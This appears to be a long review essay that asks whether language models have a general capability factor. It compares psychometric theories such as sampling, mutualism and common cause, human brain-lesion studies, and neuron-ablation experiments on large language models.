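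Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that a person's IQ is an index of many specific abilities rather than a reflection of one underlying general ability. If language models are similar, a model's position on the general factor summarises its abilities without causing them, as a share index summarises share prices.

### Abilities that strengthen each other

Sampling and common-cause theories both explain the correlations by what the tests require when they are taken. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) instead explains them by how abilities develop. In its theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child form better strategies, and better strategies use memory more efficiently.

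They adapted an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability *i*, and $a_i$ sets its speed of growth. $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, which van der Maas and colleagues interpret mainly as a biological limit. $M_{ij}$ is the amount of help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Provided the help isn't so strong that growth never stops, each ability levels off at

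final level = own limit + help from the other abilities

or $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$. The speed of growth and the starting level drop out.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They first made the limits on the abilities unrelated. The scores didn't correlate when the abilities gave each other no help, but when every ability helped every other with a weight of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fit well. Correlated limits with no help, an arrangement that resembles Spearman's theory, gave nearly the same result.

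Under mutualism, the general factor is a weighted sum of many unrelated limits, so no single quantity makes people differ. One person may score well because of high limits for memory and another because of high limits for language, and in each case the advantage spreads to the other abilities.

With only four abilities, the abilities must help each other more to produce correlations of 0.5, with a weight of about 0.16. If every limit is 52, every ability levels off at 100, because 52 + 0.16 × (100 + 100 + 100) = 100. An equivalent in a language model would be that learning to write code makes later training on mathematics more effective, and vice versa.

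Under this structure, a benchmark with a high loading might measure an ability that supports many others, or one that merely benefits from them. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one ability that strongly helped all the others and, separately, one that the others strongly helped. Each had the highest loading in its simulation.

The evidence for mutualism in people is mixed. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, Gignac (2013) tested whether the general factor grows stronger as children develop, using data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor became slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of this seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the results failed to confirm mutualism. They don't clearly refute it, because van der Maas and colleagues had shown that with stronger mutual help (weights of 0.065),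 the factor grows only for a very short early period.

### A cause outside the finished model

Separate abilities can also correlate because the same conditions shaped all of them. In a footnote, Shalizi imagines verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills that occupy different parts of the brain, depend on different genes and don't improve when the others are trained. They could still correlate because poor nutrition, disease or stress harms all three, and children who get good schooling in one tend to get it in the others. The general factor would then measure something like the quality of a child's environment.

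In language models, the outside cause could be the training budget. Suppose each model contains four separate parts, one per test, and the budget accounts for half the variance in the quality of each part. The other half comes from unrelated decisions and luck. Each test then correlates with the budget at 0.71 and with every other test at 0.5. This arrangement is statistically the same as Spearman's structure, even though the finished network contains no general part.

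Krakauer distinguishes correlations that come from shared training text from those that come from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. But because this design hardly varies among models, it can't by itself explain why some score higher than others. Differences in training text can explain that, and they are as real a cause as any mechanism.

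Krakauer also proposes a way to choose between the two explanations. If the same benchmarks still cluster together in different periods after subtracting each period's general factor, the clusters probably reflect how the networks compute. The results were mixed. Between the two middle periods, the remaining correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the one between school arithmetic and coding fell only from 0.41 to 0.32. Krakauer attributes the broad division between reasoning and execution to how the networks compute, but the samples are too small to establish that. Even perfectly stable clusters would have another possible explanation, because developers might keep collecting arithmetic and code in similar proportions for years.

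### Can better statistics separate them?

*Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) shows how to fit a modern version of Thomson's model that Bartholomew and others proposed in 2009. It concludes that this model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, even though the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. If both models allow the same correlations, testing more people wouldn't help tell them apart.

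Correlations could rule out some forms of mutualism but not all of them. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their simplest version, with equal weights, is equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. Other versions, such as one in which the helpful relations form a circle, don't match any factor model.

In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at scores directly instead of at correlations. If one factor and noise are the only influences on scores, the models' expected scores on all the tests must lie along a straight line. They need not if scores depend on thousands of independent abilities. Shalizi offers this as an idea to work on, not a finished test. It would also have trouble distinguishing Thomson's model from Spearman's original theory, in which lasting specific abilities push test-takers off the line just as Thomson's independent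 abilities do.

### Removing what test A needs

Suppose researchers damage a model that scores 100 points on each of the four tests. Predicting how many points it loses requires assuming how much each part contributes under each structure. Under sampling, each of a test's 500 elements contributes 0.2 points. Under a common cause, the general part contributes 50 points to every test, and each test's specific part contributes the other 50. Under mutualism and under an outside cause, each test's own part contributes all 100 points.

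| Structure | Remove everything A uses | Remove only what A alone uses | Remove only what all four tests use | Stop A from developing during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause inside the model | A loses 100, the others 50 | A loses 50, the others 0 | All lose 50 | Depends on whether other training builds the general part |
| Sampling | A loses 100, the others about 50 | A loses about 12, the others 0 | All lose about 12 | Depends on whether other training builds the shared elements |
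| Mutual strengthening during training | A loses 100, the others 0 | A loses 100, the others 0 | No such parts | The others end about 24 lower |
| Outside cause, separate parts | A loses 100, the others 0 | A loses 100, the others 0 | No such parts | The others lose 0 |

Removing everything that A uses shows whether A and B share parts. B loses half its score under sampling, because about 250 of its 500 elements are gone, and half under a common cause, because the general part is gone. It loses nothing if the parts are separate, even though A and B correlate at 0.5 across models in every case.

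Researchers have to remove smaller sets of parts to distinguish sampling from a common cause. Under sampling, about 62 of the 1,000 elements count towards all four tests, so removing only those lowers each score by about 12 points. With ten tests, only about one element would count towards all of them. Under a common cause, the general part contributes 50 points to every test, however many tests there are. Under sampling, researchers could also harm A and B while sparing C and D, by removing the 62 or so elements that only A and B use. Spearman's theory has no such set, because every part is either general or specific to one test. Process overlap theory implies that damage to general processes causes broad losses, while damage to one subject's processes causes losses in that subject.

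This partly answers Tredoux's objection that the elements in Thomson's model are just general ability cut into pieces, since any of them could contribute to any test. The algebra supports this objection, because the correlation $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$ is the product of two loadings, $\sqrt{p_1}$ and $\sqrt{p_2}$, exactly as in Spearman's theory. But if each piece served every test, removing any piece would lower every score. In the sampling example, removing one element lowers the scores of only about half the tests, and which tests are affected depends on the element removed.

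A common cause can be spread across many components of a model. In a comment on dynomight's *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021), tailcalled compares *g* to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, and the warmth has the same effects whatever its source. Similarly, many unrelated parts of a network might each improve every capability. Removing one would then slightly lower every test score, and a search for a single essential component would find nothing, even though the general factor had causes inside the model.

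This version also predicts larger losses on tests with higher loadings. In the invented table of models A to E, lowering the general factor by one standard deviation would lower expected scores by 0.89 standard deviations in mathematics and coding and 0.67 in history. That is about 13 percentage points in mathematics and coding but 5 in history, where the models' scores are less spread out. A researcher who compared only percentage points would underestimate how general the damage was.

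### Choosing which parts to remove

Real ablations rarely remove everything that a test uses. Under sampling, if researchers remove 50 of A's 500 elements at random, A loses 10 points and B loses about 5. B's loss stays at about half of A's however many elements they remove. Under a common cause, B's loss can range from zero to the same size as A's, depending on whether the damage affects A's specific part or the general part.

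The way researchers choose which elements to remove can also make the damage selective. If they look for and remove 50 elements that matter for A but not for B, A still loses 10 points but B loses nothing, even though the two tests share half their elements. Selective damage is therefore weak evidence of separate parts if the researchers chose their targets by comparing A with B. It does show that A depends on something B doesn't need, which rules out the extreme view that every test relies on exactly the same parts.

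Separate parts, sampling and a common cause can all produce a double dissociation, which is a pair of interventions where one harms test A more than test B and the other harms B more than A. Under sampling, removing A's elements lowers A's score by 100 points and B's by 50, and removing B's elements does the reverse. Under a common cause, researchers could produce a double dissociation by damaging the part specific to A and, separately, the part specific to B. The size of the less affected test's loss, and how it changes with the choice of parts, distinguishes the structures.

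Random damage is even less informative. Removing a random tenth of the relevant parts lowers every test score by about 10 points under all four structures. So if adding noise to all of a network's weights lowers every score, we can't tell from that which parts the tests share.

Even under sampling, a correlation also does not determine the size of the loss. Suppose one test uses 100 elements and another uses the same 100 plus 300 more. Their correlation is 100/√(100 × 400), again 0.5. Removing the smaller test's elements lowers the larger test's score by a quarter, but removing the larger test's elements reduces the smaller test's score to zero. Researchers need to damage each capability in turn to detect this asymmetry.

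### Why ablation barely tests mutualism

Under mutualism, abilities depend on each other while they develop, but not necessarily afterwards. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of short-term memory, which is essential when someone starts to learn a skill but may no longer matter once the skill is automatic. They use this to answer an old objection to sampling theory, that brain damage can have very specific effects. Damage in an adult could impair one ability and spare another, even if the two correlate in the population.

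When researchers ablate part of a language model after training, the remaining weights stay fixed. If learning code helped the model learn mathematics during training, the part that does mathematics keeps that benefit. Removing the part that handles code therefore leaves the mathematics score unchanged, just as it would if the two abilities had never interacted.

Researchers would have to intervene during training to test mutualism. Suppose they prevent A from developing in the four-ability example. Each remaining ability is then boosted by two others instead of three and levels off at about 76, because 52 + 0.16 × (76 + 76) is about 76. With separate parts and an outside cause, B would still reach 100 as long as its own training stayed the same, which is hard to ensure when the same documents train both A and B.

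Unlearning and fine-tuning fall between these cases, because the weights keep changing. If the equation still applied, B would be at 100 just after A was lost, then drift down towards 76 as training continued. A gradual decline in B would fit mutualism better than an immediate one, though ordinary forgetting could also cause a gradual decline.

### What the predictions assume

The examples assume that scores are linear in the parts, so each part adds a fixed number of points whatever other parts are present. Thomson didn't insist on this assumption, and Tredoux argues that it is implausible for complex problems, which require dependent steps in the right order.

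Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 95% of the time, and damage to a shared part lowers this to 90%. The success rate falls from 60% to 35% on ten-step problems, but only from 90% to 81% on two-step problems. Researchers could easily mistake this difference for evidence that the damaged part mainly serves the longer test. Redundancy can also hide sharing. If B can use either of two parts, removing one may have no effect on B, and researchers will then underestimate how much B shares with A. Guessing also limits how far scores can fall. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so a score that was 30% before the damage can drop only about 5 points.

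The examples also assume that parts responsible for half the differences among models are responsible for half of one model's score. But a part that is equally good in every model, such as the layer that converts text into numbers, adds nothing to the correlations, though both A and B need it. In a network with otherwise separate abilities, damaging everything A uses would damage that layer too, and B would fail along with A. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking whether the damaged model still writes normal sentences and follows the question format.

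Finally, the predictions assume that the damage directly affects only its intended target. A fat-handed intervention also changes other variables by routes that bypass the target, so it could lower B even in a network whose abilities have nothing in common.

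## What did brain lesions show about the general factor in people?

Psychologists have used focal lesions to choose between theories of the general factor. A focal lesion is a limited area of damaged or missing brain tissue, caused for example by a stroke, a tumour or a wound. In the most direct attempt, *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) concluded that lesion evidence counts against mutualism and several other theories but is consistent with a general factor. Other researchers have looked for lesions that lower the general factor itself and found some, though not always in the same place.

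### What local deficits can rule out

Statistical fit can't settle which theory correctly explains the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among cognitive abilities. Protzko and Colom therefore treat each model of it as a causal claim, with implications for what happens to other abilities when one is damaged. They argue that focal lesions in the cortex cause local deficits, not a decline across all abilities. A model passes their test only if it allows a patient to lose one ability and keep others that correlate with it in the population.

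They use this test to reject mutualism, other network models, process-sampling models, correlated-factor models and investment models, in which people use a general reasoning ability to acquire specific knowledge. Hierarchical and bifactor models pass, and one form of Thomson's bonds model possibly does too. The bonds model has no general cause, so even if every step of the argument is sound, it does not rule out every theory without one.

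The hierarchical and bifactor models pass because they contain more than a general factor. Suppose a visuospatial test, such as copying a complex figure, follows the bifactor equation

score = 0.7 × general factor + 0.5 × visuospatial factor + remainder

and a language test follows the same equation with a language factor in place of the visuospatial one. A lesion that lowers the visuospatial factor by two standard deviations lowers the visuospatial score by one and leaves the language score unchanged. A lesion that lowers the general factor by two standard deviations lowers both scores by 1.4. A local deficit is therefore consistent with a general factor, provided the lesion fell on something more specific. But it is no evidence for a general factor either, because a visuospatial factor alone would explain it.

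Defenders of the rejected theories can make a similar point. Process overlap theory also allows local deficits, so to refute it, researchers would have to show that a lesion destroyed the general processes it proposes but left performance on most tests intact. Correlated-factor models describe only correlations among broad abilities, so they don't imply that damage will spread unless one also assumes that the abilities directly affect each other.

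Local deficits in adults are evidence against mutualism only if we assume that fully developed abilities must keep supporting each other. Van der Maas and colleagues had questioned that assumption 15 years earlier.

The evidence that lesions cause only local deficits is also mixed. In a comparison group of 145 patients in *Neuropsychological evidence of multi-domain network hubs in the human thalamus*, 58 had impairments in more than one cognitive domain, though this doesn't mean they had lost every ability. In the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with much of the cortex, lesions that impaired several domains tended to lie where connections to different brain networks meet. Corbetta, Siegel and Shulman (2018), in *On the low dimensionality of behavioral deficits*, point to growing evidence that deficits after a stroke correlate across patients, so that a few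 dimensions describe much of the variation. These findings don't refute Protzko and Colom, whose claim is about the cortex, but a good theory has to explain broad deficits as well as narrow ones.

### Lesions that lower the general factor

If there is a general cause in the brain, damage to it should lower most abilities at once. Researchers look for such damage with voxel-based lesion–symptom mapping. They divide brain scans into small cubes called voxels and, for each voxel, compare the test scores of patients with and without damage there.

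Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, mapped brain lesions in 241 patients and linked low general factor scores to damage in a fairly small network of regions. Adolphs, one of the researchers, noted in a Caltech announcement that general intelligence could instead have turned out to depend on how the whole brain functions.

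Two later studies, *Rethinking the Neuropsychology of g* (Bowren, Bruss and colleagues) and *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), had larger samples. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012) studied American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) used a single test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing figure in a pattern. The test measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge.

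| Study | Patients | Score | Where damage went with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gläscher and colleagues | 241 | General factor, hierarchical analysis | Frontal and parietal cortex and the fibres connecting them |
| Barbey and colleagues | 182 | First factor of 13 intelligence subtests | Mainly left frontal and parietal cortex and connecting fibres |
| Bowren and colleagues | 402 | General factor, bifactor model | Left frontal and left posterior fibres, parts of both frontal lobes and the insula |
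| Sozer and colleagues | 473 | General factor, bifactor model | Left temporal, parietal and occipital junction, left auditory areas and left-hemisphere fibres |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | 227 | Raven's Matrices | Frontal lobes, especially the right |

Most maps of the general factor highlight the left hemisphere and white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the studies drew patients from the same registry at the University of Iowa. Sozer and colleagues' sample has only 71 more people than Bowren and colleagues' sample.

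The maps also conflict in places. According to Bownds's (2010) summary, Gläscher and colleagues linked a region in the left frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, to the general factor but not to any individual subtest. In Barbey and colleagues' data, by contrast, damage to part of the left frontal pole was associated with poor executive function (the control of attention, plans and habits) but not with a low general factor score. This distinction is hard to establish with 182 patients because the two scores correlated at 0.87.

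The conflict with Cipolotti and colleagues is sharper, because they found the greatest impairment after damage to the right side of the brain. This difference may be partly because they excluded patients with language impairments and used a nonverbal test. Sozer and colleagues left open whether language explains the left-sided maps, although they had used about equal numbers of verbal and visual tests and their map of language partly differed from their map of the general factor.

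In an earlier, smaller study, Cipolotti's group found that only right frontal damage impaired performance on Raven's Matrices and only left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. Psychologists use both tests to measure fluid intelligence. If that double dissociation holds up in larger samples, even two tests of the same broad ability depend partly on different regions.

Cipolotti and colleagues also examined the multiple-demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal areas that are active during many kinds of task. Some researchers consider this network the seat of fluid intelligence. Patients with damage to it scored no worse than patients without, and the extent of the damage made no difference. The first comparison is weak, since only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to the network. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a region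 is necessary for many tasks just because it is active during them.

### Does a location mean a mechanism?

Gläscher and colleagues investigated whether the general factor reflects the combined performance of the separate brain systems that the tests require, or depends on specialised systems that coordinate them. They favoured an explanation based on connections between regions that integrate verbal, spatial, working memory and control processes.

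The lesion map doesn't rule out the first account. A tract of white matter may contain fibres that serve many different abilities, so a small lesion there could impair all of them and lower the general factor score, even if no single process served every ability.

A lesion can also lower the general factor score without damaging a general mechanism, because the score is a weighted sum of test scores and will fall if a few tests with large weights are harmed. The subtests whose maps overlapped most with the general factor's were arithmetic, finding similarities between words, general knowledge and repeating digits. A region linked to the general factor but to no subtest, like the one in the left frontal pole, seems to be better evidence for a general mechanism, but the difference could also be due to statistical precision. A sum of many tests is more precise than any one test, so a small effect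 on several tests may be statistically significant only in the sum.

Bowren and colleagues also tested whether their maps predicted the scores of new patients, using two further groups of 101 and 100 people and adjusting for the size of each lesion. Only two of their general factor maps predicted scores significantly in both groups. One followed fibres between the thalamus and the front of the brain, and the other followed fibres that descend from the left frontal lobe. The basic map of lesion locations did not predict scores significantly in both groups, and neither did any of the maps based on which regions tend to be active together. Because they tested so many maps, two successes are modest support, and they give no figure for how accurate the predictions were.

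Sozer and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from the Iowa group's 2020 study, in which a map made from long-standing lesions predicted general factor scores measured soon after injury, using only the location of the damage. According to Cipolotti and colleagues, that study linked general intelligence to white matter deep in the left hemisphere, near where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

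Lesion location can predict narrower abilities well. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) cites methods that use it to predict over 60% of the variance in the severity of long-term aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

### Maps with and without the general factor

Sozer and colleagues asked how much the general factor affects maps of narrower abilities. They estimated visuospatial ability, processing speed, language and memory in two ways. A correlated-factors model left the general factor's contribution in each ability score, and a bifactor model separated it out. The bifactor model fit the test scores better, with a comparative fit index of 0.95 versus 0.91.

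The maps of the separate abilities resembled each other less once the general factor was removed (p = 0.010 for the maps of lesion location). The map of processing speed changed the most. It was originally centred on white matter in the left hemisphere that also appears in maps of the general factor, but nearly all of the new map was in the right hemisphere, around areas that process vision. The map of verbal memory shrank to the inner part of the left temporal lobe and nearby tissue, a region long known to be essential for forming new memories.

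Two patients with low visuospatial scores in the correlated-factors model illustrate the difference. In the bifactor model, the first patient, who had a right-hemisphere lesion, had a specifically visuospatial deficit and an average general factor. The second, who had a left-hemisphere lesion, had a low general factor but otherwise intact visuospatial ability. In the invented equation above, the first corresponds to the patient who loses one standard deviation on the visuospatial test alone, and the second to the patient who loses 1.4 on both tests. A researcher who gave them only visuospatial tests could not tell which patient had which deficit.

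This is good evidence that the general factor can blur maps of specific abilities, but it doesn't show what the general factor is. If a quantity contributes to every score, its pattern of damage contributes to every map, so removing it will tend to make the maps less alike whether it reflects a single mechanism or many overlapping processes. Sozer and colleagues found that adjusting for other variables, such as age and lesion size, had no comparable effect.

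They repeated the comparison with lesion network mapping, which uses data from healthy brains to estimate which connections a lesion disrupts, and got similar results (p = 0.003 for two versions). Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that critics have questioned the method because it gives similar maps for different conditions. That flaw alone wouldn't explain why maps became less alike after the general factor was removed, but it makes the individual network maps harder to trust.

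### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Lesion maps compare different people, most of whom were tested only after their injury, so a low score may partly reflect lower ability beforehand. Sozer and colleagues adjusted scores for characteristics such as age and education. Cipolotti and colleagues also estimated earlier ability from a reading test, on which the frontal patients averaged 105, the other patients 108 and the healthy participants 107. These adjustments help, but they can't recover each person's original profile of strengths. Researchers can measure a language model's original profile by running the benchmarks before they damage it.

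Natural lesions also damage neighbouring regions together. A stroke, for example, destroys the tissue that a blocked artery supplied. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, showed that this leads standard voxel-by-voxel mapping to put functions in the wrong place. If two regions are nearly always damaged together, researchers can't use this method to determine which one is necessary for a test. By contrast, an experimenter can disable one set of neurons in a language model, restore it and disable another.

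Recovery is harder to correct for. Patients in the Iowa registry took their tests at least three months after injury, with a median of 393 days in the latest sample, and the veterans took theirs about three decades after the war. By then the remaining tissue may have taken over some lost functions. A deficit that looks local after a year could have been broad in the first week, which would weaken Protzko and Colom's central premise. Sozer and colleagues acknowledge that their map of the general factor might partly show which lesions people recover from poorly. A language model doesn't recover from ablation without further training, though redundancy can still hide some of the damage.

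People's brains are similar enough that researchers can align hundreds of scans to one template and combine the lesions into a single map. Separately trained language models have no such common template, so researchers have to find the relevant parts again in each model before they can test whether the same capabilities decline together.

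## Do targeted ablations damage every capability or only some?

Targeted ablations can damage every capability or only some, depending largely on how researchers choose what to remove. When Han and colleagues disabled the neurons that mattered most for one task, related tasks lost about ten times as much accuracy as unrelated ones. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), switching off as few as three neurons made models of about 70 billion parameters score zero on every benchmark.

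### How attribution patching selects neurons

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tested language, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as what someone feels. Each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain, although nobody has yet tested many of the tasks in brain scans. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

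Every problem has two versions that differ slightly but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The largest model has about 2.5 million neurons of the kind studied, so disabling them one at a time would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates the importance of all of them at once:

1. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation just before the answer.
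2. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much the model's preference for the right answer over the other one would change if that neuron's activation rose slightly.
3. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.
4. Add up the results for all the problems in a task, and select the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals.

The score of neuron *i* on one problem is therefore

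$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with the same activations but no influence on the choice of verb has a gradient of 0 and scores 0.

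The score is approximate because a neuron's effect is only roughly proportional to the change in its activation, so Han and colleagues also tested the selected neurons directly. They ran the model on one task but gave the neurons selected for a different task the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. For instance, while the model completes "The keys on the table", the neurons selected for addition get their activations from "The key on the table". If the model now answers "is", verb agreement depends on neurons that also matter for addition. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks.

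### Selective damage across 46 tasks

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that about 23% of one task's neurons also mattered for another task in its domain, compared with about 6% for a task in a different domain. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

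Ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
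| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the 25.9-point average because it has the most tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If all four domains counted equally, the average losses would be about 19 points within domains and 2.4 across them. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar; for example, the same kind of addition appears in digits and in words. The evidence for social reasoning is the weakest, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

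The same pattern appeared in all six models, but it depends on the number of neurons disabled. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15 points within the targeted domain and 1 point in other domains, averaged over the four domains. Disabling the top 5% lowered them by 43 and 17 points. The most important neurons for a task therefore seem fairly specialised, while the less important ones serve more domains. This resembles process overlap theory, in which each test draws on both general processes and ones specific to its domain. But disabling 5% of a network's neurons might lower many scores however the network is organised.

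Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the groups might only reflect wording. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters that does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. If wording alone produced the groups, they should have been clearer in GPT-2. However, GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so it may not have detected the differences the scores depend on.

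As a more direct check, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, groups based on neurons scored 0.78 and the best groups based on wording scored 0.39. Wording therefore explains some of the neuron-based grouping but probably not all of it.

### What a difference score can miss

The attribution formula gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem, however much the answer depends on it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 whenever the model adds two numbers, whether the problem is 86 + 15 or 86 + 16. The difference in activation is 0, so the neuron's score is 0, even if switching it off would ruin all the model's arithmetic.

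General-purpose parts of a model, such as those that keep the question available, track the steps of an argument or maintain the requested answer format, might be almost equally active on two problems that differ by one digit. The models could therefore contain a part that supports all four domains but does not appear in the overlap figures. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has shown that these models contain such a part.

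The main ablation also fails to disable a neuron that is always equally active, since replacing an activation of 3 with another 3 changes nothing. Setting activations to zero would disable such a neuron, but Han and colleagues did this only to the neurons they had already selected. They also ran their checks with zeros and average values on only one model. Changing the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking used to select neurons still depends on differences in activation. The controls for wording and for GPT-2's poor performance address a separate question.

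When average activations replaced those of the selected neurons, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Most of the original damage therefore came from giving the model misleading information, not from taking information away, so the original losses don't measure how much of each ability the selected neurons provide. The damage was still selective, because losses in other domains were below 1 point whichever domain's neurons were replaced.

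The method could still detect some general machinery. A part that copies whichever number or name the problem requires would activate differently on the two versions, so it could score highly. But the analysis covers only neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and only at the last position before the answer. It leaves out attention heads, which move information between positions. To look for general machinery properly, researchers could rank parts by how much zeroing them harms one task, then test whether zeroing the top-ranked parts harms all the other tasks.

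### Do circuits for different tasks share parts?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough for a task. To test a set, they ran the model on one version of a problem but gave every connection outside the set its value from an alternative version. They kept the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

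One study of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters compared five tasks on the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. The circuits for the form tasks barely overlapped with one another, although they should overlap strongly if the form of language had its own machinery. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of form tasks, 0.11 for pairs of the other tasks, and 0.11 for pairs with one task from each group.

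This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues, who found that language was the most separate domain. Differences in the models, the tasks or the size of the sets could explain the conflict. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from neurons instead of connections, they had to include far more than 0.1% of the model to preserve 85% of its performance. In Han and colleagues' data, overlap was 4.3 times as high within domains as across them at the 0.1% cutoff, but only 1.4 times as high at 5%. Large sets may include so many widely used parts that the specialised ones no longer stand out.

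Hanna and colleagues got clearer results when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They used a scale where 0 means no better than running the whole model on the wrong version of the input and 1 means normal performance. Circuits for form tasks scored a median of 0.11 on other form tasks, and circuits for the remaining tasks scored a median of 0.14 on each other's tasks. Between the two groups, the median was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. The scores are all low, but the tasks separated into the expected groups, and did so more cleanly when the researchers repeated the test with neurons. Two circuits can apparently do similar work even if they share few parts.

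Every circuit included all of its model's feed-forward layers, which Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone (MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward layer). These layers could be the general machinery that Han and colleagues' method might miss, but each contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks may use different ones. Removing the connections common to all circuits only lowered the median overlap between circuits from 0.11 to 0.10.

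Circuits, like attribution patching, leave out anything in the model that works identically on both versions of the prompt. The connections outside a circuit still run on the alternative version, so those shared processes continue to work. A circuit is therefore enough for a task only in combination with them.

### Why can three neurons disable a whole model?

Qin and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal harms a model most overall. They added random noise to a short text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with the top-ranked, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words) at each step.

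All 21 models tested had a set of 3 to 45 neurons whose ablation severely damaged the model. Ablating three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. (The abstract gives the larger rise for a 72-billion-parameter model, but the results table gives it for Gemma-7B.) After ablation, three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

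On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with four options per question, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 29% to zero after ablation, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Scores this low suggest that the models lost the ability to give any usable answer, which would hide whatever else they could still do.

The perplexities support the same conclusion. A model with no knowledge of language would treat all tokens as equally likely and have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 256,000 for Gemma. Gemma-7B's perplexity after the ablation was vastly higher, so the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Removing these neurons therefore disrupted signals that the rest of the network depends on, as well as removing knowledge or skill.

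Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons control core language processing rather than particular tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't make them a general capability factor. Every score depends on these neurons, as it does on the layer that converts text into numbers, but weak and strong models both have them, so their presence doesn't explain why some models score higher than others.

Less severe damage would be more informative. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million, but zeroing any three raised it only to between 23 and 25. The neurons are redundant, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have found almost no effect. Researchers could zero three of the four, which leaves the model able to write, and use benchmarks to test whether reasoning, knowledge and grammar all decline.

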